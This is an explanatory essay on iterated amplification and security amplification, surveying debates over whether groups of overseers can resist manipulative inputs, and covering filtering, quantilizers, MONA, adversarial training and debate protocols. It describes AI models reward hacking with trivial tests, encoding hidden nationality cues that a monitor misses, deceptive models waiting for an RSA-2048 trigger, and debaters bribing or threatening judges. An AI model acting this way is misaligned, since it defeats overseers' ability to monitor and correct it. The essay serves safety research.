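A large AI company could spend even 500 person-years on checking, but it could not check 10³⁰ queries, which would keep everyone on Earth busy for hundreds of trillions of years. Christiano also described the restricted overseer as someone who can answer the billion most common queries, and checking all of those would take 4,000 to 5,000 person-years.

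A random sample of a hundred million queries gives a much weaker guarantee than a complete check of a list of the same length. If the sample contains no attack, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about three random queries in a hundred million are attacks. That puts the simplest attack above roughly 25 bits. Rarer attacks remain, and an attacker can choose one. Even a query that comes up on average once in a hundred million draws has a 37% chance of never appearing in the sample.

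If testers work through a finite list of queries and the copies can read nothing else, no untested query can reach the copies. Drawing queries at random would take about 1.9 billion tries to cover a list of a hundred million equally likely queries. After a complete check, developers could store the analyst's answers in a table and use the table in her place. It is unclear whether an overseer this limited could still do useful work.

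The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, applies a strict rule about sampling in its work on neural networks. As one of its researchers describes it, the rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A model that does well on a hundred random inputs may do badly on average, and training may even have taught it to fool its examiners. The same researcher is willing to learn about the outside world from samples, because nature hasn't been optimised to fool examiners. By this reasoning, sampling is a fairer test of the analyst than of a model trained to imitate her, because nobody has optimised the analyst to pass the test. However, an attacker may have optimised the queries she will meet afterwards.

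### Safe members in an unsafe group

The argument so far assumes that a group is safe if all its members are. Christiano lists this as a separate requirement and doesn't claim to have met it. Even if no copy is corrupted, the copies could still assemble Langlois's program from harmless fragments or make a plan based on a mistaken description of the user's values.

Christiano also worried about ideas and habits that spread through a large group. Suppose some copies begin marking their questions as urgent. The others sensibly answer urgent questions first, so more copies adopt the habit to get faster answers. In a group with far more members than there have ever been people, this kind of selection could happen on a vast scale. The patterns that survived would be those that copies were most likely to pass on, whether or not they helped the user. Christiano feared that some patterns might end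 up working toward goals of their own and resisting correction, even though every copy meant well.

He thought that applying security and reliability amplification to groups as well as individuals would probably solve this problem, but he found the question confusing and said the tools to analyse it were missing. The complexity measure isn't such a tool, because it scores what a single reader sees, while a pattern of this kind may be spread over thousands of ordinary-looking messages.

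The researcher at ARC describes the same difficulty in neural networks. No single neuron can be deceptive. Deception comes from how neurons interact, so someone who examined a network one neuron at a time would never find it. Dividing a dangerous system into simple pieces therefore works only if the pieces can't combine to cause harm, and ARC looks for pieces that are independent as well as simple. Copies of the analyst are not independent, and an intruder who wrote their input can arrange for a series of reasonable replies to add up to a bad answer.

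### Attempts to repair the argument

In 2019 Christiano proposed a different foundation, which he called *ascription universality*. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it knows everything that any simpler computation could know. If such a computation has worked out how to trick the analyst's group, a universal group would also know that the trick will work, and could refuse to cooperate.

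The formal version compares two sets of beliefs from the point of view of an observer. Let E be the observer's expectations, E₁ the group's and E₂ those of some other computation. The group's beliefs *dominate* the other computation's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

This means that whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, her best estimate of X is what she expects the group's estimate to be. If she learns that the group gives a message a 5% chance of being an attack and the other computation gives it 90%, her own estimate is 5%. The group is universal if it dominates every computation up to a certain size.

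An observer who trusts the group in this way doesn't expect a trick to succeed, but if an attacker tries enough computations, one may succeed by chance. Christiano answers that the group should dominate the whole search, including the step that selects the successful computation. The group then has to keep up with a much larger computation.

The definition doesn't fill the gaps in the 2018 argument, because it relies on the security the argument was meant to provide. Christiano didn't expect a group of people to be universal if they could read anything, because complex inputs would probably make them behave badly. He would again limit what each person could read, and thought the group might need further protection even then.

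The definition also has a gap, which *Nuances with ascription universality* illustrates with a lookup table. An AI system that is secretly planning to deceive its programmers fails the test, because its hidden reasoning contains information that its answers leave out. A table that stores all the system's outputs gives the same deceptive answers but has no hidden reasoning to find, so it might pass. Distillation could produce something similar if a powerful group trains a fast model to give harmful answers without passing on the reasoning behind them. *Nuances with ascription universality* concludes that developers may need to be able to inspect the training process as well as the finished model. Christiano replied that he agreed the training process is what matters, and that he expected the right definition to help with securing HCH too.

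Christiano also proposed using the group to check its own work. One part of the group looks for the best reason to think that a record of the work is compromised, and another part decides whether the reason holds up. The group does this three times and takes a majority vote on the yes-or-no answer. Suppose a piece of work fails at random one time in a million, and each check takes ten times as much work and so is ten times as likely to fail. At least two of the three checks then fail about three times in ten billion. The vote can't remove systematic errors, but Christiano hoped that a malicious process running inside a group of honest people could corrupt only a small part of the work, so that a smaller group could detect it. At the end of 2021 this method still had no complete formal definition.

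Nobody appears to have published a measure of complexity that makes the 2018 argument work. ARC's current approach is to estimate from a model's weights how often it would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is low enough. This still requires a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which the ARC researcher considers the most neglected part of the agenda.

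## The objection that small pieces remove good judgment

Even a repaired complexity argument would show only that a copy of the analyst is safe while she reads simple messages. Critics asked in 2018 whether someone who reads only simple messages still has the judgment that made her worth copying. If she doesn't, the group may be of little use. It may not be secure either, because people rely on the same judgment to notice manipulation.

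### Two kinds of overseer

Most descriptions of amplification bring to mind a group of competent colleagues. The analyst receives a report on last night's traffic, spends between fifteen minutes and a day on it, and reads whatever she likes, including everything her assistants send back. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) calls her a *high-bandwidth overseer*. A *low-bandwidth overseer* may read only messages from a finite set, both for the question she receives and for the replies to her own questions. She has to pass on everything else unopened.

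Saunders concluded that Christiano's plan needs the low-bandwidth version, because a high-bandwidth analyst can read the intruder's entire argument and pass it on.

Saunders also thought readers could easily count the evidence for the plan twice. A reader pictures the competent colleagues and finds the plan plausible, then takes Christiano's confidence as further support, although Christiano is confident about a different version. Evidence against the version with competent colleagues would still count against Christiano's, because if people who can read anything can't solve hard problems by delegating to each other, people who can read very little can't either.

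### A table in place of the analyst

A low-bandwidth analyst can receive only a limited set of messages, so a table of her recorded answers could replace her. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a job should also doubt that many copies of the analyst could do it.

A table isn't necessarily too simple, since a computer's processor can run any program using only a small range of trivial instructions. But somebody has to write the program. Likewise, before the analyst starts answering, somebody has to work out how she should divide tasks into tiny pieces. Saunders lists several hard problems that people would have to solve first. They would need a way of dividing tasks that keeps the copies corrigible without losing too much skill, a definition of corrigibility precise enough to check the division against, and an explicit method for handling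 philosophical questions. A high-bandwidth analyst could deal with much of this as it came up. Given a good summary of a decision, she might choose well without any theory of how to choose.

Amplification appealed to people partly because the AI would learn from humans how to reason, and so pick up their common sense about what other humans want. In the low-bandwidth version, as Saunders describes it, people first work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI then learns from that reasoning.

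One commenter on his post thought this might be an improvement. People already reason explicitly when they break down a mathematical problem, and nobody thinks they are less human for it. Explicit reasoning is also easier to predict than intuition, and if people compare the two and prefer the explicit version, it is probably better. But the plan would require explicit reasoning even where people prefer their intuition. The same commenter later became less optimistic, because the tasks might be so small that they would need an enormous amount of structure, some of it incomprehensible to people.

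Another suggestion was to use both kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth group would work out the procedures once, and a low-bandwidth group would follow them from then on. A group of 10²⁰ copies might be almost certain to run into a corrupting message, while a group of 10¹⁵ might avoid one and still be large enough to write the procedures. But a corrupted group could hide an attack in the procedures, and the attack would then reach whoever checked them.

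### The sentence that the translator never sees

The translator in Dai's example can use much of her French only by reading whole sentences, so the copies lose the use of that knowledge. Dai asked Christiano to demonstrate the method on a sentence beginning "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". It could mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the class had some undisciplined children, who tended to be restless.

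Christiano's procedure finds the first meaning by splitting the sentence after "class", collecting possible meanings for each half and combining them. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* he concedes that finding the second would take much more work. The group would have to search a very large database for similar uses, or go through all the nearby meanings that a writer might have confused with this one. A fluent reader may hear the second meaning immediately. Dai worries that readers with a shallow grasp of a language often don't realise that a sentence is ambiguous, so the copies wouldn't know to look for another meaning.

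Christiano thought a group could still translate well by turning the text into a detailed description of its meaning, then turning that description into the other language. Copies would ask whether a phrase was an idiom, or where similar phrases occurred. This is a real method, but it replaces the translator's intuition with linguistics, so every copy will share any mistake that all linguists make.

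The distilled model also has to learn the intermediate steps. Dai pointed out that machine learning in 2018 could learn translation from pairs of sentences, but could not learn to do the linguistics that Christiano's approach required. Today's language models can both translate an idiom and explain it, so that gap has narrowed. The problem remains wherever a result is easier to predict than to derive. For example, a model might learn to predict some property of a molecule from measurements long before it could learn to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics. Christiano accepted that this restricts iterated amplification in general.

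His main reply was that the group could use outside sources to make up for lost skills, even if it knew no French after enough rounds. *Universality and security amplification* requires only that this "impoverished overseer" be *universal*, which means that a large enough group of its copies could become arbitrarily capable instead of getting stuck at some level.

This reply works fairly well for French, because dictionaries exist and the group can compare several translators. But the reply still depends on the restricted overseer being universal, which nobody has shown. *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) leaves open whether even large teams of ordinary humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works even though people fundamentally can't understand it.

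### Learning from outsiders how to be helpful

Dai thought that helping people might be like translating. Suppose the head of security tells the analyst to make the alerts stop. She knows he wants her to deal with the intruder, not switch off the alarm. She knows this from her general sense of what people want and from what she has learned about him. She also weighs his words against his interests and makes sure he can still overrule her. She could explain very little of how she does all this. Copies of her who each saw only a few words of the request would probably take it literally.

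The group can't look up helpfulness in a dictionary, so it would have to learn from outside advisers. Dai argues that the same problem then arises with the advisers. If the group shows an adviser large pieces of a situation, an attack can corrupt her, and she will then teach the group a corrupted idea of helpfulness. If it shows her only small pieces, she can't use her judgment either. Dai also wonders what the literal-minded copies would add, since developers could train an ordinary machine learning system on the same advice.

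Christiano had already said that using outside information means weighing benefits against risks. He claimed only that he might have separated this difficulty from the problem of training the agent, not that he had removed it. Separating them would be useful because the group could treat an adviser's opinion as evidence rather than an instruction. But somebody still has to look at the large pieces, and Christiano doesn't explain how to protect that person.

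Christiano had a better answer to the claim that the copies would stop being corrigible. Dai imagined a user who asks an AI system to make money, and a system that secretly hacks into the user's bank because it hasn't realised that the user would object. Christiano regarded this as incompetence. The system would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that the user would otherwise stop it. This definition requires much less of the copies. They can miss ambiguities in a request and still be corrigible, as long as they don't deceive the user or weaken the user's ability to correct them.

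Dai accepted that he had been using the word differently and added a note to his post. He still expected that a system much worse than people at understanding its user would have to refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano agreed that a simple overseer could not reliably detect ambiguities, but hoped the group would gain that ability as it grew. He called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection.

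Christiano's definition therefore deals with the fear that small pieces would make the copies disloyal, but not the fear that they would make the copies inept, which is also a security problem. An experienced analyst may sense that an email is a fraud before she can say why. If that sense depends on reading the whole email, a group that reads it only in small pieces loses that sense as well as avoiding the danger of reading the whole email.

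### Settling an argument with a single pixel

Recognising a picture seems to be another skill that people can't break into small pieces, since a person sees a cat without knowing how. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes Christiano describing a game meant to show that a group could do it anyway. Two debaters argue about what is in an image that the judge can't see. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disagrees, the first makes a simpler claim, perhaps that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at.

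After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify the image by following the same chain of claims upward from the pixels. Even a debate about a large image could be short, because if each exchange halved the disputed area, twenty exchanges would reduce a million pixels to one.

A commenter replied that this works only if the judge can understand the difference between the categories. People can tell apart two men who look alike, often without being able to describe how their faces differ. A debater could measure the distance between a man's eyes, but the judge would not know which distance belonged to which man. Somebody would have to find out by comparing many photographs, and the judge's own ability to recognise the two men would not help.

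The debaters in the game also have an advantage over the copies, because they can see the whole picture. The game is good evidence that a judge who sees almost nothing can check a correct description, but weaker evidence that copies who see almost nothing could come up with one. The copies might have to try an enormous number of claims about lines and angles before reaching "cat", unless an earlier round had produced a model that could suggest the right ones.

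### Why use a person at all

Dai thought that if the copies can't use their own feel for language or people, they would be working as "human transistors", carrying out steps that somebody else had designed, and developers might as well program those steps into a computer. Christiano gave two reasons to use amplification instead. The steps might amount to an algorithm that works but is far too slow, and repeated distillation could produce a fast approximation of it. Also, a person who reads only short messages can still express far more than hand-written code can.

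Christiano thought the first reason was more important. Dai pointed out that it doesn't require a person, and Christiano largely agreed. *Universality and security amplification* describes the aim as a simple "core" for reasoning, a set of basic questions and answers that could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour if a system used them enough times. Christiano thought that if amplification works, there is about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core that people understand. Otherwise, he expected it to use a messy core learned from humans.

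Saunders defended keeping the person by arguing that, in a world without dictionaries, teaching someone to answer questions about what a word might mean would be much easier than compiling a dictionary. Dai replied that dictionaries do exist and aren't very expensive to make. He wanted an example where instructing a person was so much easier than writing an algorithm that it justified the risks of using a person.

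If humans are universal at all, a core must exist, since it could consist of every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. But that core would be far too large to check for attacks, and Christiano acknowledged that finding a small one seems to require a better understanding of intelligence. His 50% estimate is about what the core would look like if the plan succeeded, so it isn't evidence that a small core exists. The clear advantage of an explicit core is that developers could examine it directly, which they can't do with a person's intuition. But its good judgment would come from the people who designed it, so relying on it would mean largely conceding Dai's point about the analyst.

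### Mistakes in the way a task is divided

Dai also worried that security amplification would add weaknesses of its own, because dividing a task into subtasks is a lot like programming, and programmers make mistakes. When Christiano said he mostly hoped to rely on security amplification to stop an AI system from exploiting weaknesses in its overseer, Dai replied that he was already assuming it would be used.

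Suppose the copies have a procedure for deciding whether a note explains some unusual traffic. They check who wrote the note, whether that person may schedule backups, and whether a backup would produce that much traffic, but nobody thought to check when the note appeared. An intruder who copies the files on Monday can plant a note on Tuesday that passes every check, even though each copy has done her part perfectly. Voting won't help, because all the copies follow the same procedure. A single analyst reading the whole file might well have noticed the date.

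Such a flaw doesn't come from any weakness in the analyst, so making her harder to fool doesn't remove it. More rounds of amplification might help if some copies examined the procedure itself, but they would need to know what a complete procedure looks like.

Mistakes may also be hard to trace. When a neural network translates a sentence badly, training can work backwards from the error and adjust every parameter that contributed to it. A programmer with a faulty translation program can check whether each part's output sounds right. Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that the copies can't check their work this way, because they no longer have a sense of what sounds right.

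Saunders suggested starting from the corrected final answer. At each step, a copy would ask how the answers below her should have differed, then pass the correction down. But suppose two large branches of the group estimated how likely two meanings were, and the group chose the wrong meaning. The correct answer doesn't show which of the many judgments in either branch was wrong. Saunders thought the group might adjust all of them slightly and try again, much as neural network training does.

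Christiano expected instead to add the failure to a database of experience and trust the process that makes decisions from it to do better next time. This could work for ordinary mistakes, which tend to recur. It gives less protection against an intruder, who can look for a flaw that has never caused a recorded failure and may need to use it only once.

### A bureaucracy in which nobody understands the work

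Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that good people in small roles would make a good group. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he criticized *capability amplification*, the attempt to make the group more capable than its members. He called Christiano's group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The room's answers may be excellent, but the man can't use them to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what they mean.

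His example was an advanced method for training neural networks called Hessian-free optimisation. Suppose each member of the group runs for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end. A long series of such people could invent the method only by carrying out a program that contained understanding none of them had. Letting them depart from the rules wouldn't make the program safe, since they couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

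Yudkowsky then connected this to security. If the group became more capable by searching for whatever its members approved of, and the search was much smarter than the members, he would expect the search to hack them, because people "are not secure systems".

Christiano agreed with much of this, including that well-meaning members can together carry out a harmful search, and that the developers would then face the original problem again. But he thought a group goes wrong when some process in it is optimising for the wrong thing, not merely because its members don't see the whole. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can divide intellectual work, and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

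This reply gives developers a more precise condition to aim for, but no method of meeting it. The loss of skills makes the condition harder to meet. When a person solves a problem through a flash of insight that the copies can't reproduce, Christiano would instead generate many possible solutions and have the group evaluate them. He recognised that such a powerful search may turn up a solution that attacks the evaluators. The plan would then work only if the group could judge solutions securely by working on small pieces, even when it couldn't find those solutions that way.

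Public discussion of these questions faded after 2018 and 2019. Some years later, a reader on the forum LessWrong asked why people rarely talked about the security amplification proposal any more, and said they had found one passing reference to it in the previous three years. Another reader answered that it sounded like building a bureaucracy out of many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well. In November 2025, Dai included iterated amplification in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to make clearer to others, and linked to his 2018 post.

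## The alternative of filtering inputs and limiting search

Evan Hubinger, who worked on iterated amplification at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, doubted that an overseer confined to tiny messages could do much useful work. He wanted the analyst to keep reading whole reports and developers to protect her from dangerous ones in other ways. They could screen the messages she receives, train the AI system without searching for her mistakes, or check the finished model for dangerous behaviour.

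### A filter in front of the analyst

*Filtered HCH* is a version of HCH in which a filter between copies blocks any message strange enough to be a possible attack. The receiving copy reads everything else in full. Hubinger favoured something like this but gave few details. Saunders suggested some filters while discussing how to limit a model that seeks approval. An automatic check could allow only sentences from a library that people wrote in advance, or only direct quotations from human writing. Or a sceptical person could reject whatever she didn't understand, while a model imitating her rejected whatever looked unlike its training data. Saunders warned that this last idea might fail in some obvious way.

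Any filter can also be fooled. A person has to read the messages to screen them, so the intruder's argument could manipulate her instead of the analyst. A model inherits the mistakes of the people it learned from and adds weaknesses of its own. A group of copies could do the screening, but it would have to be harder to fool than the analyst, and building such a group is the problem security amplification is meant to solve.

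A fixed rule, such as a list of permitted sentences, would end this regress because applying it takes no judgment that someone could manipulate. But an analyst who reads only the sentences on the list is again a low-bandwidth overseer.

Filtering looks better if danger is easier to recognise than to resist. A filter can block any log entry that gives its reader orders, without having to work out whether the security team is the real threat. If the filter's weaknesses differ from the analyst's, the intruder also has to beat both. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes Go experiments by FAR.AI that suggest how much protection this gives. An adversary trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, won 97% of its games against it. Without further training, it won about 3% against two other strong programs. But a Go player on the team needed only a few games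 to adapt the strategy, and then often beat one of those programs, Leela Zero. Using a different system therefore stopped most copied attacks, but gave much less protection against someone who could adapt the attack over a few tries.

Suppose one plan in a million would fool the analyst and a filter catches 999 of every 1,000 such plans. A blind search of ten million plans then has a 1% chance of getting one past the filter, compared with near certainty without it. This large gain comes only once unless the filter also improves with every round, and it disappears if the search can learn from what the filter blocks.

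Strangeness may be the wrong thing to filter for. One participant in the discussions of HCH pointed out that people tend to answer an odd message with a less odd one, so a bizarre pattern of flashing lights would spread poorly from copy to copy. The messages that spread best would probably look like exaggerated forms of ordinary human feelings, such as loyalty or indignation, and a filter for oddities would let them through.

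### Copying the group or seeking its approval

Distillation can train the fast model, M, in two ways. In *imitation*, M learns to minimise

E‖M(x) − Amp(M)(x)‖,

which is the average distance between its answer to a question x and the amplified group's answer. In reinforcement learning, M proposes answers, the group rates them, and training strengthens whatever gets high ratings.

The choice between imitation and reinforcement learning matters for security. Reinforcement learning fully rewards M for a plan that would fool the group, and over millions of tries M will probably find one. Imitation rewards M for such a plan only if the group would have written it themselves.

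Hubinger also argued that people can at least reason about the result of perfect imitation, because that result is HCH, a tree of humans. Perfect approval-seeking would produce a tree of humans mixed with models that seek their raters' approval, and nobody knows how that would behave. Raters could write their own answers first and then score the model's answer by how closely it matched theirs. Hubinger doubted that this would help, because seeing the model's answer could change how they scored it.

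The research organisation Ought moved from *factored cognition*, in which a group produces an answer in pieces, to *factored evaluation*, in which the group judges an answer in pieces. Factored cognition suits imitation, while factored evaluation suits reinforcement learning. Dai questioned the move, suspecting that models rarely exploited their reward functions in published experiments only because the experiments used too little computing power.

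Christiano's reason was that M will eventually be too weak to copy the group, which becomes harder to copy with every round of amplification. Suppose the group writes a defence plan after tracing an intruder through thousands of log lines. A smaller model that imitates the group may produce a document with the right headings and invented details, because that is the closest it can get. A model that learns from ratings could find a simpler plan that it can carry out properly. Dai suggested that the group could simplify its demonstrations, as a teacher does for a child, and make them harder as the model improved.

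One compromise allows some search but keeps the model close to an imitator. A *quantilizer* ranks the plans an imitator might write and picks one at random from the top 1%. If one in a million of the imitator's plans would fool the group, at most one in 10,000 of the plans in the top 1% would. A model that always picks the highest-rated of ten million plans has no such limit. According to FAR.AI, developers of language models already need a similar restraint, because the models that score outputs rate some kinds of gibberish highly. Dai objected that a quantilizer gives up the best plans along with the worst, and that nobody knows how much it has to limit the search.

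Christiano's more basic objection was that limiting search during training doesn't remove the need for a secure judge. Searching many actions for the one with the highest rating is a good way to solve problems, and a system that never does it will lose to one that does. The group also searches when it solves a problem. Dai replied that the group's searches would be safer. A training algorithm applies the same precautions everywhere, but the group knows the situation and can decide how many candidates to try and which kinds to avoid. This helps only if the group has some idea of where its own judgment is weak.

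Saunders preferred imitation wherever it would work, but he thought that many problems, such as finding better ways to divide tasks than people already know, might require searching for outputs that would be approved. Hubinger would have told the people in HCH not to run arbitrary programs. Dai replied that a group told to do only arithmetic would be perfectly safe, so a claim that HCH is safe means little without an account of how much HCH can still do. Hubinger accepted the point.

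FAR.AI subjectively rated the risk that a model would exploit its overseer as high for most reinforcement learning schemes and medium for amplification by imitation. Under imitation, a copy of the model has a strong incentive to avoid questions that would make it fail, but it also has unusually good information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer can spread through the tree.

### Rewarding each step in advance

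Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, kept reinforcement learning but limited how far ahead it searches. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up all the rewards in a task, so an early action can pay off by making a later trick possible. An AI system might send the analyst reassuring reports all week so that she approves a bad plan on Friday. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the system chooses each action a in a situation s to maximise

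rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps don't count. The system can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that all had the same correct output, so a useless program could pass them. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on independent tests.

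In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers set up the task so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

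The approval has to come from a prediction, not a result. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as approval, the hidden code came back. A very capable predictor can cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the code and correctly forecast a high reward, and an overseer who relied on their forecast would reward the trick. An amplified group could make the same mistake if asked how well a plan would score instead of whether the plan was good.

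MONA does not protect the analyst from a single message that fools her, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the model still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives approval. They advise developers to choose steps small enough to judge accurately. They also expect MONA to reduce ability, since it would probably never find something like AlphaGo's Move 37, a brilliant move that looked like a blunder to experts. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

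Their main experiments used approval signals that were not learned from examples, but a large system would probably need a learned one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested learned approval in a small grid game where an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two.

| Training | Steps of training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
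|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | about 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | about 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original MONA data. Heath attributes the low score in the last row to too little training. An agent that rarely pushes even one box into the hole has had little chance to learn a trick that needs two boxes and a camera, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

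### Two guarantees for the trained model

Even a perfect judge can produce a dangerous model if training goes wrong, so Christiano wanted two guarantees from every round of training. The *performance guarantee* requires the model to do well on average over the tasks it encounters. The *control guarantee* covers the worst case and requires that the model never work against the people in charge, on any input. A model that misses one log line in a thousand can still meet both guarantees because developers can correct it, but a model that disables its own correction on even one input in a billion fails the control guarantee, even though it still meets the performance guarantee.

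Dai noticed a gap in the argument that these guarantees would carry over from round to round. A group that never misbehaves might still fail to notice misbehavior in the model it is training. Christiano answered that roughly half of the group's tasks would be attempts to verify that the current model is safe, so a group that did well on average would have to do well at those too.

*Adversarial training* is one way to carry out the check. A person or a second model searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and developers then train the model on those inputs. Daniel Ziegler described a test of this on AXRP in 2022. His team wanted a model to continue fan fiction without ever adding an injury, which stood in for a catastrophe. The training doubled the time that human attackers needed to find a failure, but they could still find one.

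Christiano explained why some failures will always remain. If it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure, a year of searching finds 24 failures. If the world then tests the model a thousand times as thoroughly, it finds ten more, and one of those could be a catastrophe.

### Inputs that nobody can write down

Some failures can't be found by any search. A deceptive model could behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. Testers can't show the model those factors until someone finds them, but the model would identify them at once by multiplying them together.

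*Relaxed adversarial training*, which Christiano proposed, lets the adversary describe an input instead of producing it. "A message that contains the factors of RSA-2048" would count as a description, or *pseudo-input*. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* bases the penalty on an estimate of

P(the description comes true in use) × P(the model misbehaves, given that it does).

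If the factors have a 1% chance of appearing and the model would then misbehave 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.9%, even though nobody has seen the input.

Estimating the second probability requires looking inside the model, because nobody can run it on the input. Hubinger would use the amplified model for this. It should have all the ordinary model's knowledge, including what might trigger bad behaviour, but it may also share the ordinary model's aims. He would therefore rely on earlier versions that the developers trust. If the developers found a fault, they could use binary search on the saved versions to find where it began, which takes about ten checks for a thousand versions, and retrain from there. Dai objected that the overseer would have to recognise every possible kind of attack. Hubinger agreed that this was an open problem, and hoped that the overseer could accept only models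 whose reasoning it could verify.

The overseer also has to withstand a model that training pushes to exploit it. FAR.AI argued in 2023 that greater capability doesn't necessarily protect an overseer, again citing KataGo. KataGo chooses moves by searching ahead from a neural network's initial evaluations, much as an amplified group builds on one person's judgment. The first attack on it exploited a shallow weakness, and searching 32 positions was enough to defeat it. A later attack exploited a deeper weakness and still won 76% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions, far more than the roughly 2,000 that make it superhuman.

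The loan experiment shows that a model can learn to hide information from a monitor, but not that the monitor's penalties taught it to. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it hid the information anyway. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

### A faithful copy of a mistake

Adversarial training fixes behavior that a model's overseer would not accept. If the model reacts wildly to a nonsense string, a tester can find the string, the overseer can mark the response as wrong, and training can correct it.

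The analyst's mistake about nightly backups is different, because she and the model both call the thief's two o'clock copying harmless. The adversary may find this input, but she will say the model did not misbehave on it, and further training will make the model repeat her mistake more reliably. Even a perfect tool for reading the model's reasoning would show only that the model had learned what she taught it.

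ARC's research plan lists its missing definition of good behaviour and the tools for examining a model as separate problems. The definition could be a function far too slow to use in practice.

Christiano's control guarantee requires less of the overseer, because she only has to recognise behaviour that clearly works against people. She could be wrong about backups and still notice a model trying to disable its own correction. But if the intruder's argument has convinced her that the security team is the enemy, she may approve of that attempt too.

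## Debate protocols that tolerate some manipulated answers

In a debate, a second AI system wins if it can show the analyst what is wrong with the intruder's argument. Irving and his co-authors based their 2018 proposal on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, when a debater tries to manipulate the analyst, the opponent can easily win by quoting the manipulative sentence and explaining the trick. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives some evidence that an opponent helps when the judge is an AI.

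### When the judge misses the refutation

Exposing a manipulation helps only if the judge recognises that the answer was manipulated. Suppose the honest debater points out that the two o'clock traffic went to an outside address, where no backup would go. If the judge is an analyst who is sure that all traffic at that hour is from backups, they may treat this as a quibble and rule for the dishonest debater.

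*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 24 debates that its strongest AI judge got wrong. Twelve came from a test of logical reasoning, and the judge's faulty logic caused 11 of those mistakes. The honest debater had often found the flaw in the dishonest argument, but the judge made no use of it. Six of the other 12 debates had ambiguous questions, and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer.

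Some attacks might stop the judge from weighing the opponent's reply. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) suggests that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or resort to bribes and threats. A threat can work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believes it. If a message takes over the judge the way malicious input takes over a faulty program, the opponent's reply can't undo the damage. The 2018 premise assumes that such attacks don't happen. The 2019 paper left open how gradually debate fails as the judge gets further from the ideal.

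### Letting one debater overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving, first author on the 2018 paper, now works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In May 2025 he proposed, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a debate protocol that could cope with a judge who makes systematic errors.

He starts from a large computation that consults a human at its leaves. Running it in full would be too expensive, so the debaters pick out the steps that matter. The human is an *oracle*, something the computation can question without seeing how it works:

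H : X → ΔY.

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers.

Suppose the computation is safe if H makes no mistakes, or only random ones. The analyst makes some systematic mistakes as well, and nobody knows where they are. Irving's assumption, which he calls G, is that there aren't too many:

H is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions x drawn from µ.

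Here ε is a small number such as 0.001, and µ is a distribution over questions (not the one Christiano used to define complexity). If developers know where some of the errors are, they can deal with those separately.

Alice, an AI debater, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true. Bob, another, tries to show that it is false, and Irving gives him an unusual power. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks every question with a 0 or a 1, under two rules:

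- If the debate asks H a question with R(x) = 1, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.
- R can mark at most an ε-fraction of questions, so the probability that R(x) = 1, for x drawn from µ, is at most ε.

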